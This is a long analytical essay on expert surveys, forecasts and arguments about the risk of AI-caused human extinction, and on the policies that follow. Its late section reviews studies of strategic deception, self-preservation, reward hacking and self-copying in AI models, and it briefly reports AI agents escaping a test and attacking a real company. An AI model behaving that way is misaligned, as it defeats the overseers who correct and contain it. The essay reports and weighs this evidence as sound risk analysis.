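AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. For its 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or to a comparably severe and lasting disempowerment of humanity. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported the 5% as the mean, which hides how much the researchers disagreed.

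AI Impacts published its 2024 survey in September 2026. It covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, and more than half gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, according to Alexander. The median therefore seems to have doubled since 2023, but opinion may have changed much less. Grace and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 had already given at least 10%, depending on the question. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a few people switch from 5% to 10%.

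People who work on existential risk give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. One attendee put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely.

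The lowest figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, which Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests). After months of making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, the two groups still disagreed widely about AI.

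| Group | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | More than half gave at least 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
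| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

The tournament's question left out disempowerment, which probably explains part of the gap between the tournament's experts and the summit's attendees. That omission can't explain why the tournament's AI experts gave a figure eight times as high as the superforecasters', since both groups answered the same question.

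*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Favouring a slowdown doesn't imply any particular probability of extinction. Someone could want one because of job losses or cyberattacks, or because even a 1% chance of extinction seems too high.

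### How the question changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5% for a version that asked about extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, and 10% for one that asked only about cases caused by people's inability to control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. As in Tversky and Kahneman's study of forecasters, mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

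Questions about dates have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

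The largest effect came from changing how people express small probabilities. Karger and colleagues showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys, Grace doubts that this undermines the 5% median. She argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that those who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. These are good reasons to think that most respondents didn't mean a tiny number. But some may have had no number in mind until they saw the question, so its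 format could have largely determined their answers.

Survey results also depend on how catastrophe is defined. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Hurricane Harvey met that definition in 2017, when it cost about $125 billion. We can therefore infer almost nothing about extinction from these estimates, even though they seem much worse than the AI Impacts results.

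When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, only 3% named an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is consistent with AI Impacts' findings, because a person can think there is a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But it suggests that few researchers think much about extinction unless somebody brings it up.

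Even professionals can misreport what a question measured. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that reality most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but the two are different. If every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the average answer would be 23% even if nobody thought it could be the most common choice. The blogger titotal helped expose the mistake and the institute corrected its report, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

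### Who answers and who enters the field

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among the researchers in that survey. The audience was hardly typical of the public, because people who aren't worried about AI rarely attend events about it. Its members also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years later, when AI was much more capable.

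The summit's attendees were also a selected group. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for sharing a particular outlook, then described the results as the views of the field's leaders. Career choice also selects for certain views. About 70% of philosophers who specialise in religion believe in God, compared with fewer than 20% of philosophers in general, and one reason is that believers are more likely to take up the subject. Similarly, people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to take up AI safety. Other AI researchers may tend to hold the opposite view, because people seldom devote a career to a technology they expect to be a disaster.

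AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to about 20,000 published researchers, but only 15% took part in 2023. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader objected that researchers who weren't worried may have been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. If 45% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among those invited would be 29%.

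Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that most respondents received $50, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. If questions about extinction annoyed people, more of them should have quit when they saw one. Women replied less often and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with first degrees from Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate would have made the survey's results too low.

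Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%, which is Grace's best evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety aren't responsible for that figure. However, while these respondents may be more representative of ordinary researchers, their answers are weaker evidence about the risk because they have thought less about it.

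Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported other complaints. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, thought the questions were too vague. Critics of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, said that speculation about such risks draws attention away from discrimination and other present harms. Grace partly accepts the complaint about vagueness. The survey can't separate extinction from disempowerment within the 5%, and some written comments suggest that the share for extinction is small. The complaint about attention may justify funding different research, but it doesn't show that the survey's answers are wrong.

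Despite these problems, the surveys show that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, contrary to the common belief that nobody does. On the 2023 question that produced the least concern, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. That is about 1,000 published researchers, even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero.

### Warnings from company staff

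In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within two days, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine experts. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on testing alignment at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

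Others avoided numbers and used phrases that readers could take to mean 2% or 40%. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

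These people have seen more of the newest systems than most of the academics who answered the AI Impacts survey. Hubinger's figure is also much more alarming than the survey medians because it covers only ten years. But the people who spoke up aren't a representative sample of company staff, because they did so while a colleague's warning was dominating the news, when an employee who thought the risk was 0.1% had little reason to join in.

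Many people suspect a commercial motive. In the three versions Alexander describes, companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to obtain rules that only large companies can meet. He rejects all three, partly because researchers outside the companies are just as worried. The 2024 survey supports him on this point, since most respondents were academics. He also mentions Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. Hinton put the chance of AI destroying humanity between 10% and 50%, and Bengio became a campaigner. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

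Alexander somewhat overstates how independent these examples are, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023. But Hinton spoke out after leaving, and others gave up a great deal to do so. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Company leaders' worries also often predate their companies, as Amodei's did.

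This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, though a sincere person can still ask for rules that suit their employer. People who leave to campaign about AI have interests too, since they need donors and an audience. Company staff have at least as much reason to play the danger down, because they must justify their work to customers, regulators and themselves. Coxon says executives soften their language in the press and sound more afraid in private. If that is true, their public statements understate their fear, and a reader who discounts those statements as hype will underestimate it further.

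### Whether good forecasters of progress can forecast catastrophe

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction yet, but Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, examined 18 months of forecasts of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most people did but also underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

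The 2022 tournament had a similar result. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The institute's later panel also looks too cautious. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of its forecasts implied much slower progress than company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was close. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems. A quarter gave 30% or less. By the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Spread evenly over 15 years, the 60% would give any one year only a 4% chance.

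These failures are a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI. To see how much they affect forecasts of extinction, one can split such a forecast in two:

chance of extinction by 2100 = chance of superhuman AI by 2100 × chance of extinction if it arrives

Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of causing extinction if it did. If Todd's results persuaded this person that superhuman AI was certain to arrive by then, the estimate would double to 0.76%. That is about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%, so most of the disagreement would remain. Arrival dates matter much more when estimating the risk over a shorter period. Someone who raised the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 from 2% to 50%, without changing the chance that it would cause extinction if it arrived, would have to multiply their estimate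 of extinction by 2030 by about 25.

They might have to change the other number too. A person who expected slow progress probably imagined decades in which to test each system and write laws, and faster progress would leave less time for either. But Todd's results can't show how much the number should change, because none of the forecasts he scored was about whether people would lose control of AI.

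Company leaders' better record of predicting AI progress is also weak evidence that they can predict catastrophe. They know what their unreleased models can do and how much they plan to spend, which helps them predict next year's models but gives them no advantage in predicting a war or the fall of a government. Some of their success may also be luck, since people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and AI happened to advance very fast.

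Superforecasters have a different weakness, which is that they earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics that were settled within a year or so. For those questions, past cases often gave a useful base rate, and forecasters soon learned of their mistakes. Superforecasters are cautious about dramatic predictions, and this usually makes them more accurate because most dramatic predictions fail. But it made their forecasts of AI progress less accurate, and nobody can yet tell whether it does the same to their forecasts of extinction.

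### Opinions that repeat the arguments

Suppose a reader has studied instrumental convergence and competition between developers, thinks they justify a 10% risk estimate, and then learns that a famous researcher also estimates 10% because of the same two arguments. This should reassure the reader that they haven't made an obvious mistake, but it gives them little new reason to worry, because treating the researcher's opinion as separate evidence would count the arguments twice.

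Ordinary AI researchers' opinions may overlap fairly little with the published arguments. If only about a fifth of these researchers have heard of instrumental convergence, most can't be relying on a careful study of it, though many will have met the idea under another name. They may be drawing on experience, such as years of watching trained systems do things that nobody intended, which would make their opinion more independent of those arguments. But they may be repeating what Hinton said on television, and the surveys can't distinguish these explanations.

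The overlap is probably much larger for the summit's attendees, many of whom have read the same books and papers and discussed them with one another. Their estimates may be higher because the arguments become more convincing with study, or because people who found them convincing kept studying. Paying randomly chosen researchers to spend a month on the arguments for and against could help distinguish these explanations. The tournament came closest to this experiment, and months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between its two sides.

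Experts add most when they report something that outsiders can't see. Besides estimating the risk, Hubinger said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. An outsider can judge whether the general arguments justify a figure above 10%, but would find it much harder to learn whether a leading company has such a plan. Anthropic could also disprove the statement by publishing one.

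## How much the arguments support together

General arguments overlap with one another as well as with experts' opinions, so it is easy to count the same evidence more than once.

Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 99. This person then hears three arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the arguments are independent, the ratios multiply:

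1/99 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/99, or a probability of about 21%

If all three arguments restate the same premise, only the first one counts, and the odds are 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%. Real arguments usually overlap only partly. If the second has a ratio of 1.5 after accounting for the first, and the third has a ratio of 1.2 after accounting for both, the probability is about 5%.

The calculation should also include reassuring evidence, which has ratios below 1, because someone who counts only arguments for danger can reach a high figure whether or not the danger is real. Two independent reasons for optimism, each with a ratio of 1/3, would bring the 21% back down to 3%.

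### Premises that the arguments share

The table shows what each general argument mainly supports and what it takes for granted.

| Argument | What it mainly supports | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising an imperfect goal | AI's aims will differ from people's | AI controls enough to do permanent damage, and people can't correct it |
| Instrumental convergence | AI with such aims would seek power and resist correction | Its aims are far enough from people's, and it could succeed |
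| Competition | People will use AI before they know it is safe | Careless development is dangerous |
| Selection | AI that is hard to remove will become common | People can't recognise or control the traits they select |
| Failing institutions | People won't correct problems in time | The problems are severe and permanent |
| Other species and conquest | Superior ability brings control | AI's aims conflict with people's |
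| Expert opinion | Any of the above | Experts know something that the published arguments leave out |

Almost every argument in the table depends on AI becoming better than people at most of what matters, and on people being unable to correct it. Most also require AI's aims or effects to conflict with what people want. The premise about ability looks fairly secure after the progress of 2026, but the other two are much less certain. A good way to correct AI, or to keep its aims and effects in line with what people want, would weaken several arguments at once.

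Some of the arguments also support different premises of a single larger argument. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the philosopher Leonard Dung's case that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung argues that people will be able to build AI capable of this, that they will build it because nobody can get everyone to hold back, that some of it will be misaligned because alignment is so hard, and that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because power is useful for most goals. Competition supports the second premise, imperfect goals the third and instrumental convergence the fourth.

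Each of these three arguments supports a premise in the case for catastrophe, not the whole conclusion, and evidence for one premise can raise the overall estimate only so far. If a necessary premise is already 80% likely, proving it multiplies the estimate by at most 1.25 (1/0.8), unless the proof also makes the other premises more likely. If a premise is only 10% likely, proving it could multiply the estimate by 10. Someone who already expects companies to hurry therefore learns little from another example of a race, but would learn a lot from good evidence about the fourth premise, which Thorstad disputes.

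### Arguments that prove too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning leads to a conclusion that everyone knows is false. One can check this by replacing "AI" with something else that fits the premises and seeing whether the predicted disaster happened.

The argument that AI is dangerous because people are rushing to use a powerful technology they don't understand would also have applied to X-rays. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, and within months doctors and showmen were using them, although nobody knew what they were or what they did to the body. X-rays burned many people and killed some, but they never threatened humanity.

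Suppose people applying the argument would have judged 60% of harmless technologies and 75% of existentially dangerous ones to be existential risks. The likelihood ratio is then 75/60, or 1.25, which would raise a 1% estimate to only about 1.2%. If they would have reached that judgment equally often for both kinds, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would not change.

Adding detail can restore an argument's force. X-ray machines don't pursue goals, copy themselves or resist being switched off. If 2% of harmless technologies and 30% of dangerous ones could do all of this, the ratio between the two rates would be 15, and the 1% estimate would rise to about 13%. These percentages are invented. History can help us estimate the first, by showing how often an argument applies to harmless technologies, but not the second, because it contains no existential catastrophes.

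The comparison with corporations works in the same way. Grace also applies the test to the claim that the more intelligent party ends up in control. This is mostly false among people. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Defending the claim requires explaining how AI would differ from a clever person, and Grace suggests that the combined capability of AI systems matters. Systems that were together slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could.

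Each added detail makes the argument more informative but gives it another way to fail, because the detail has to be true of AI. *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects to avoiding this by replacing a specific case with a general class that has more worrying members. A guide dog is a large carnivore, and large carnivores sometimes eat people, but anyone who knows that it is a guide dog should ignore the figures for large carnivores. Similarly, an AI that defends itself well against hackers needn't also defend itself against its owners, even if both count as resisting pressure.

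Reassuring arguments can also prove too much. The claim that people always panic about new technology would also have been a reason to dismiss warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol. The claim that nothing like this has ever happened was true of a single bomb destroying a city until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A person may find an argument convincing and still suspect that it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this situation:

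P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe that the argument implies, and P(X | not A) is the probability the person would give if the argument were flawed.

Suppose someone thinks an argument that implies a 50% risk has a 20% chance of being right, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.108, or about 11%. The table shows two other cases.

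| Risk if the argument is sound | Trust in the argument | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 11% |
| 99% | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 5% | 0.5% |

In the second row, the person's argument implies almost certain doom, and doubt about the argument nearly halves their estimate. In the third, the person has a reassuring argument and is 90% confident in it, but doubt still makes their estimate about fifty times higher. Doubt moves every estimate towards what the person would believe without the argument, and this changes extreme estimates the most.

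Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with arguments for safety. Before physicists switched on a particle collider called RHIC in New York State, a safety analysis put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below 1 in 500 million per year of operation. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit. The analysis did contain a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that we could only be here to observe it if the Earth had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, and calculated a lower limit on the risk than the original analysis had.

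A very small probability estimate can give a false sense of precision. The 2017 paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure by itself.

Several independent arguments can make a mistaken conclusion much less likely. The collider's defenders first argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth and other bodies without destroying them. If that was wrong too, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Nobody has such a series of arguments for the safety of superhuman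 AI, and the case for catastrophe also lacks one to the extent that its arguments depend on the same premises.

The formula is awkward to use because it needs a probability of catastrophe for the case in which the argument fails. For a collider, that probability can be very small because most physics experiments don't endanger anyone. For AI, choosing it means choosing a starting estimate of the risk before considering the argument.

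### Who has to prove what

The starting probability can affect the conclusion more than the arguments do. Three independent arguments with likelihood ratios of 3 raise a starting probability of 0.01% to about 0.3%, 1% to 21%, and 10% to 75%.

Besides the rarity of extinction, AI Impacts gives three general reasons to start with a low estimate of the risk: nobody has tested this style of reasoning against experience, many people find extinction by uncontrolled AI absurd, and there are few plausible examples of how it would happen. The lack of testing is the strongest of the three. A sense of absurdity is much weaker evidence, since nuclear weapons would have seemed absurd to most people in 1900.

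The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case against basing policy on any probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good record. An insurer has past accidents, and an astronomer can combine the laws of motion with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no close past cases and no such theory. A good record on elections doesn't help either, because it doesn't show that someone can forecast an event as different as an alien landing or an AI catastrophe.

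A good forecasting record can hide large errors about rare events. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart confidently under a common scoring rule. This is a strong reason not to trust the difference between 1% and one in a million. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a figure of 20%, because a forecaster who gave 20% to many events that almost never happened would soon have a bad record.

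Others argue that an unprecedented technology has no safe default. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather might make its rubber seals fail. They had no large statistical trials, and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that managers had expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe. The paper argues that doing nothing is also a choice, and that people cannot avoid relying on rough probabilities when they have to choose.

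That is right, but NASA would have lost little by waiting for a warmer day, and we would lose far more by pausing AI for years. The paper also rejects the objection that taking tiny risks of huge disasters seriously would forbid almost everything, because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor dispute those probabilities. Ord and colleagues have a better answer to the objection. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but holding on to it might too, and the two possibilities cancel out. They don't obviously cancel for AI, because people have described mechanisms by which building it could lead to disaster.

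Much of this dispute confuses how likely a catastrophe is with who should have to justify a policy. A juror who thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty can still be right to acquit, because the state needs a stronger case before it takes away someone's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that people who want to restrict what others may do should have to justify it. They could be right even if the risk is high, and the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't mean that AI is safe.

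One of their critics, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people check who has been right about AI progress. This check works for forecasts of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but not for forecasts of extinction. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help much either. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, points out that this trend would probably imply a very low risk, but would describe today's AI rather than the technology people worry about.

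### Where people actually disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether people who disagree widely about AI risk have different values or different facts. They used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, from 2018 to 2026. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked.

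The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. For each of these, they looked for the root of the disagreement, a point that would still divide the two speakers if they agreed on everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
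|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40% | 29% |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 39% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% |

Guests talked most about present facts but disagreed more about causes and forecasts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and stresses that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.

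Koçak and colleagues describe the underlying question as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to think that people design AI and can therefore control it, while pessimists tend to think that its abilities and failures emerge in ways nobody foresees.

Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. Still, the result fits the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which months of discussion changed few minds. It also suggests that more striking tests of current models will often fail to settle the argument, because both sides can accept the test results and disagree about what they imply for later systems. Evidence about whether people can detect and reverse failures as AI improves should do more to settle it.

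### Grading the evidence for loss of control

The most systematic assessment of the experiments so far is an October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues, which examines 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. Three of its authors separately assessed how well each study measured its target property, how much of that property it covered, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each of these as reasonable, a reason for caution or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

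Uuk and colleagues counted a study with any insufficient score as "speculative". If the scores were mostly cautionary, they rated the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the result. If the scores were mostly reasonable, they rated it "highly" plausible or implausible. They then combined the studies of each property. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in total.

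| Property | For | Against | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Carrying a wrong goal over from training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
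| Knowing about itself and its situation | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

No study scored "reasonable" on whether its result would hold outside the experiment. The self-preservation studies, for example, put models in artificial crises where resisting people was an obvious way to protect a goal, so the models may have been playing the part the scenario suggested. The only study graded "highly" was evidence against danger, because the models it tested did badly on tasks that required them to understand their own situation.

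The grades depend a lot on how strict the judges are. Stricter scoring would make six of the eight properties speculative, while more generous scoring would make agency and strategic deception highly plausible. One study of models faking their aims counts as evidence for self-preservation, self-knowledge and deception, so all three would lose support if it turned out to be misleading.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight grades into an estimate for loss of control. They treat all eight properties as necessary for loss of control, but nobody knows whether together they would be sufficient, and no tested model describes how they interact. The chance that one system has all eight depends heavily on whether the properties tend to arise together. That would still not be the chance of a catastrophe,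 because people might contain the system.

This refusal is sensible, and a long list of alarming experiments should not be treated as a large total. But the review is a poor reason to feel safe. It covers models released up to the middle of 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked a real company. Nobody staged that attack, so it didn't have the main weakness of the laboratory studies. The review also leaves out the gradual handover of decisions to AI. Some of the evidence it finds missing may never be available, because no responsible researcher would let a model try to spread across the open internet.

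### What general evidence can justify

Some policies require less agreement about the risk than others. Governments can require developers to report serious incidents, protect employees who reveal problems and pay for better tests without first agreeing whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%. These measures would also help with fraud, cyberattacks and ordinary accidents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend all three measures, along with early warning systems. Uuk and colleagues, who take the danger of losing control more seriously, also want more testing and incident reporting.

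General arguments can also justify preparing to stop AI development before anyone decides to stop it. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to govern AI that could transform society, so they have to start before such AI exists. Preparation could include giving officials the legal power to halt a training run, deciding which test results would lead them to use it, and knowing where the largest collections of chips are. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to be readier to change course if AI develops differently than expected. But they would probably object to some of the monitoring, because a government could misuse a register of computers or the power to switch them off.

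General arguments are less useful for choosing a particular defence, because knowing that AI is dangerous isn't enough for a government to decide which defences to pay for. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk into the hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable the exposed things are. If the hazard is an engineered virus, people need vaccines, disease monitoring and controls on laboratories. If it is nuclear war, they need safer command systems and fewer warheads. If AI itself tries to dominate people, they need to know how it gets electricity and parts, and whether they could cut off the supply.

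Benthall concludes that people worried about extinction should pay more attention to viruses and nuclear weapons themselves. This is good advice, since defences against those threats would be worth having even without AI. But someone who thinks a superior AI would find another route will not trust a defence against any single route. For that person, the general argument favours defences that act on AI itself, such as limits on what it can control or a reliable way to switch it off.

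Some policies can't suit both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition, including through models that anyone can download, so that society doesn't depend on a few companies whose systems share the same flaws. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government has to judge how likely such an AI is before it can choose whether to promote competition, and it may have to use the rough estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

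### Whether it can justify a halt

Some people think the general case is already strong enough to justify halting the development of more powerful AI. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), whose writer also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers human extinction possibly more likely than not and calls for an international ban on such development. It accepts that other measures might reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of how governments could avoid extinction says that a long halt would have to be global and enforceable. Besides monitoring chips, governments could restrict the publication of methods that make superintelligence much cheaper to build, and steer leading researchers towards safer work.

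Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should reject restrictions on developing AI because they consider them unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They argue that if advanced AI were concentrated in a few places, one stolen model or one failed alignment method could affect everyone, and fewer outside researchers could study the systems. Enforcement would also require increasingly harsh methods as training gets cheaper. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but want a stronger justification when a policy restricts people before any harm has occurred. According to Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, its other objections are that such policies restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm and that they bypass the normal processes of government.

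The best reply came from a reader of their first essay, who argued that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but should not have to be helpful if it is high.

The two sides find it so hard to agree because even a small risk of extinction can justify an expensive halt. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, the lives of the 340 million people in the United States are worth about $4,400 trillion, so a halt that cost $10 trillion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.23 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could therefore support a halt, even without counting other countries or future generations.

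But the calculation assumes that a halt would lower the risk. Suppose it has a 60% chance of working and lowering the risk by 2 percentage points, and a 40% chance of driving development into secret military projects and raising the risk by 3. The expected change is zero, so even enormous stakes would not justify the halt. General arguments about AI mostly concern how dangerous it is. Whether a halt would work depends on verification, what rival governments would do and how cheaply people could train AI in secret, all of which need separate evidence.

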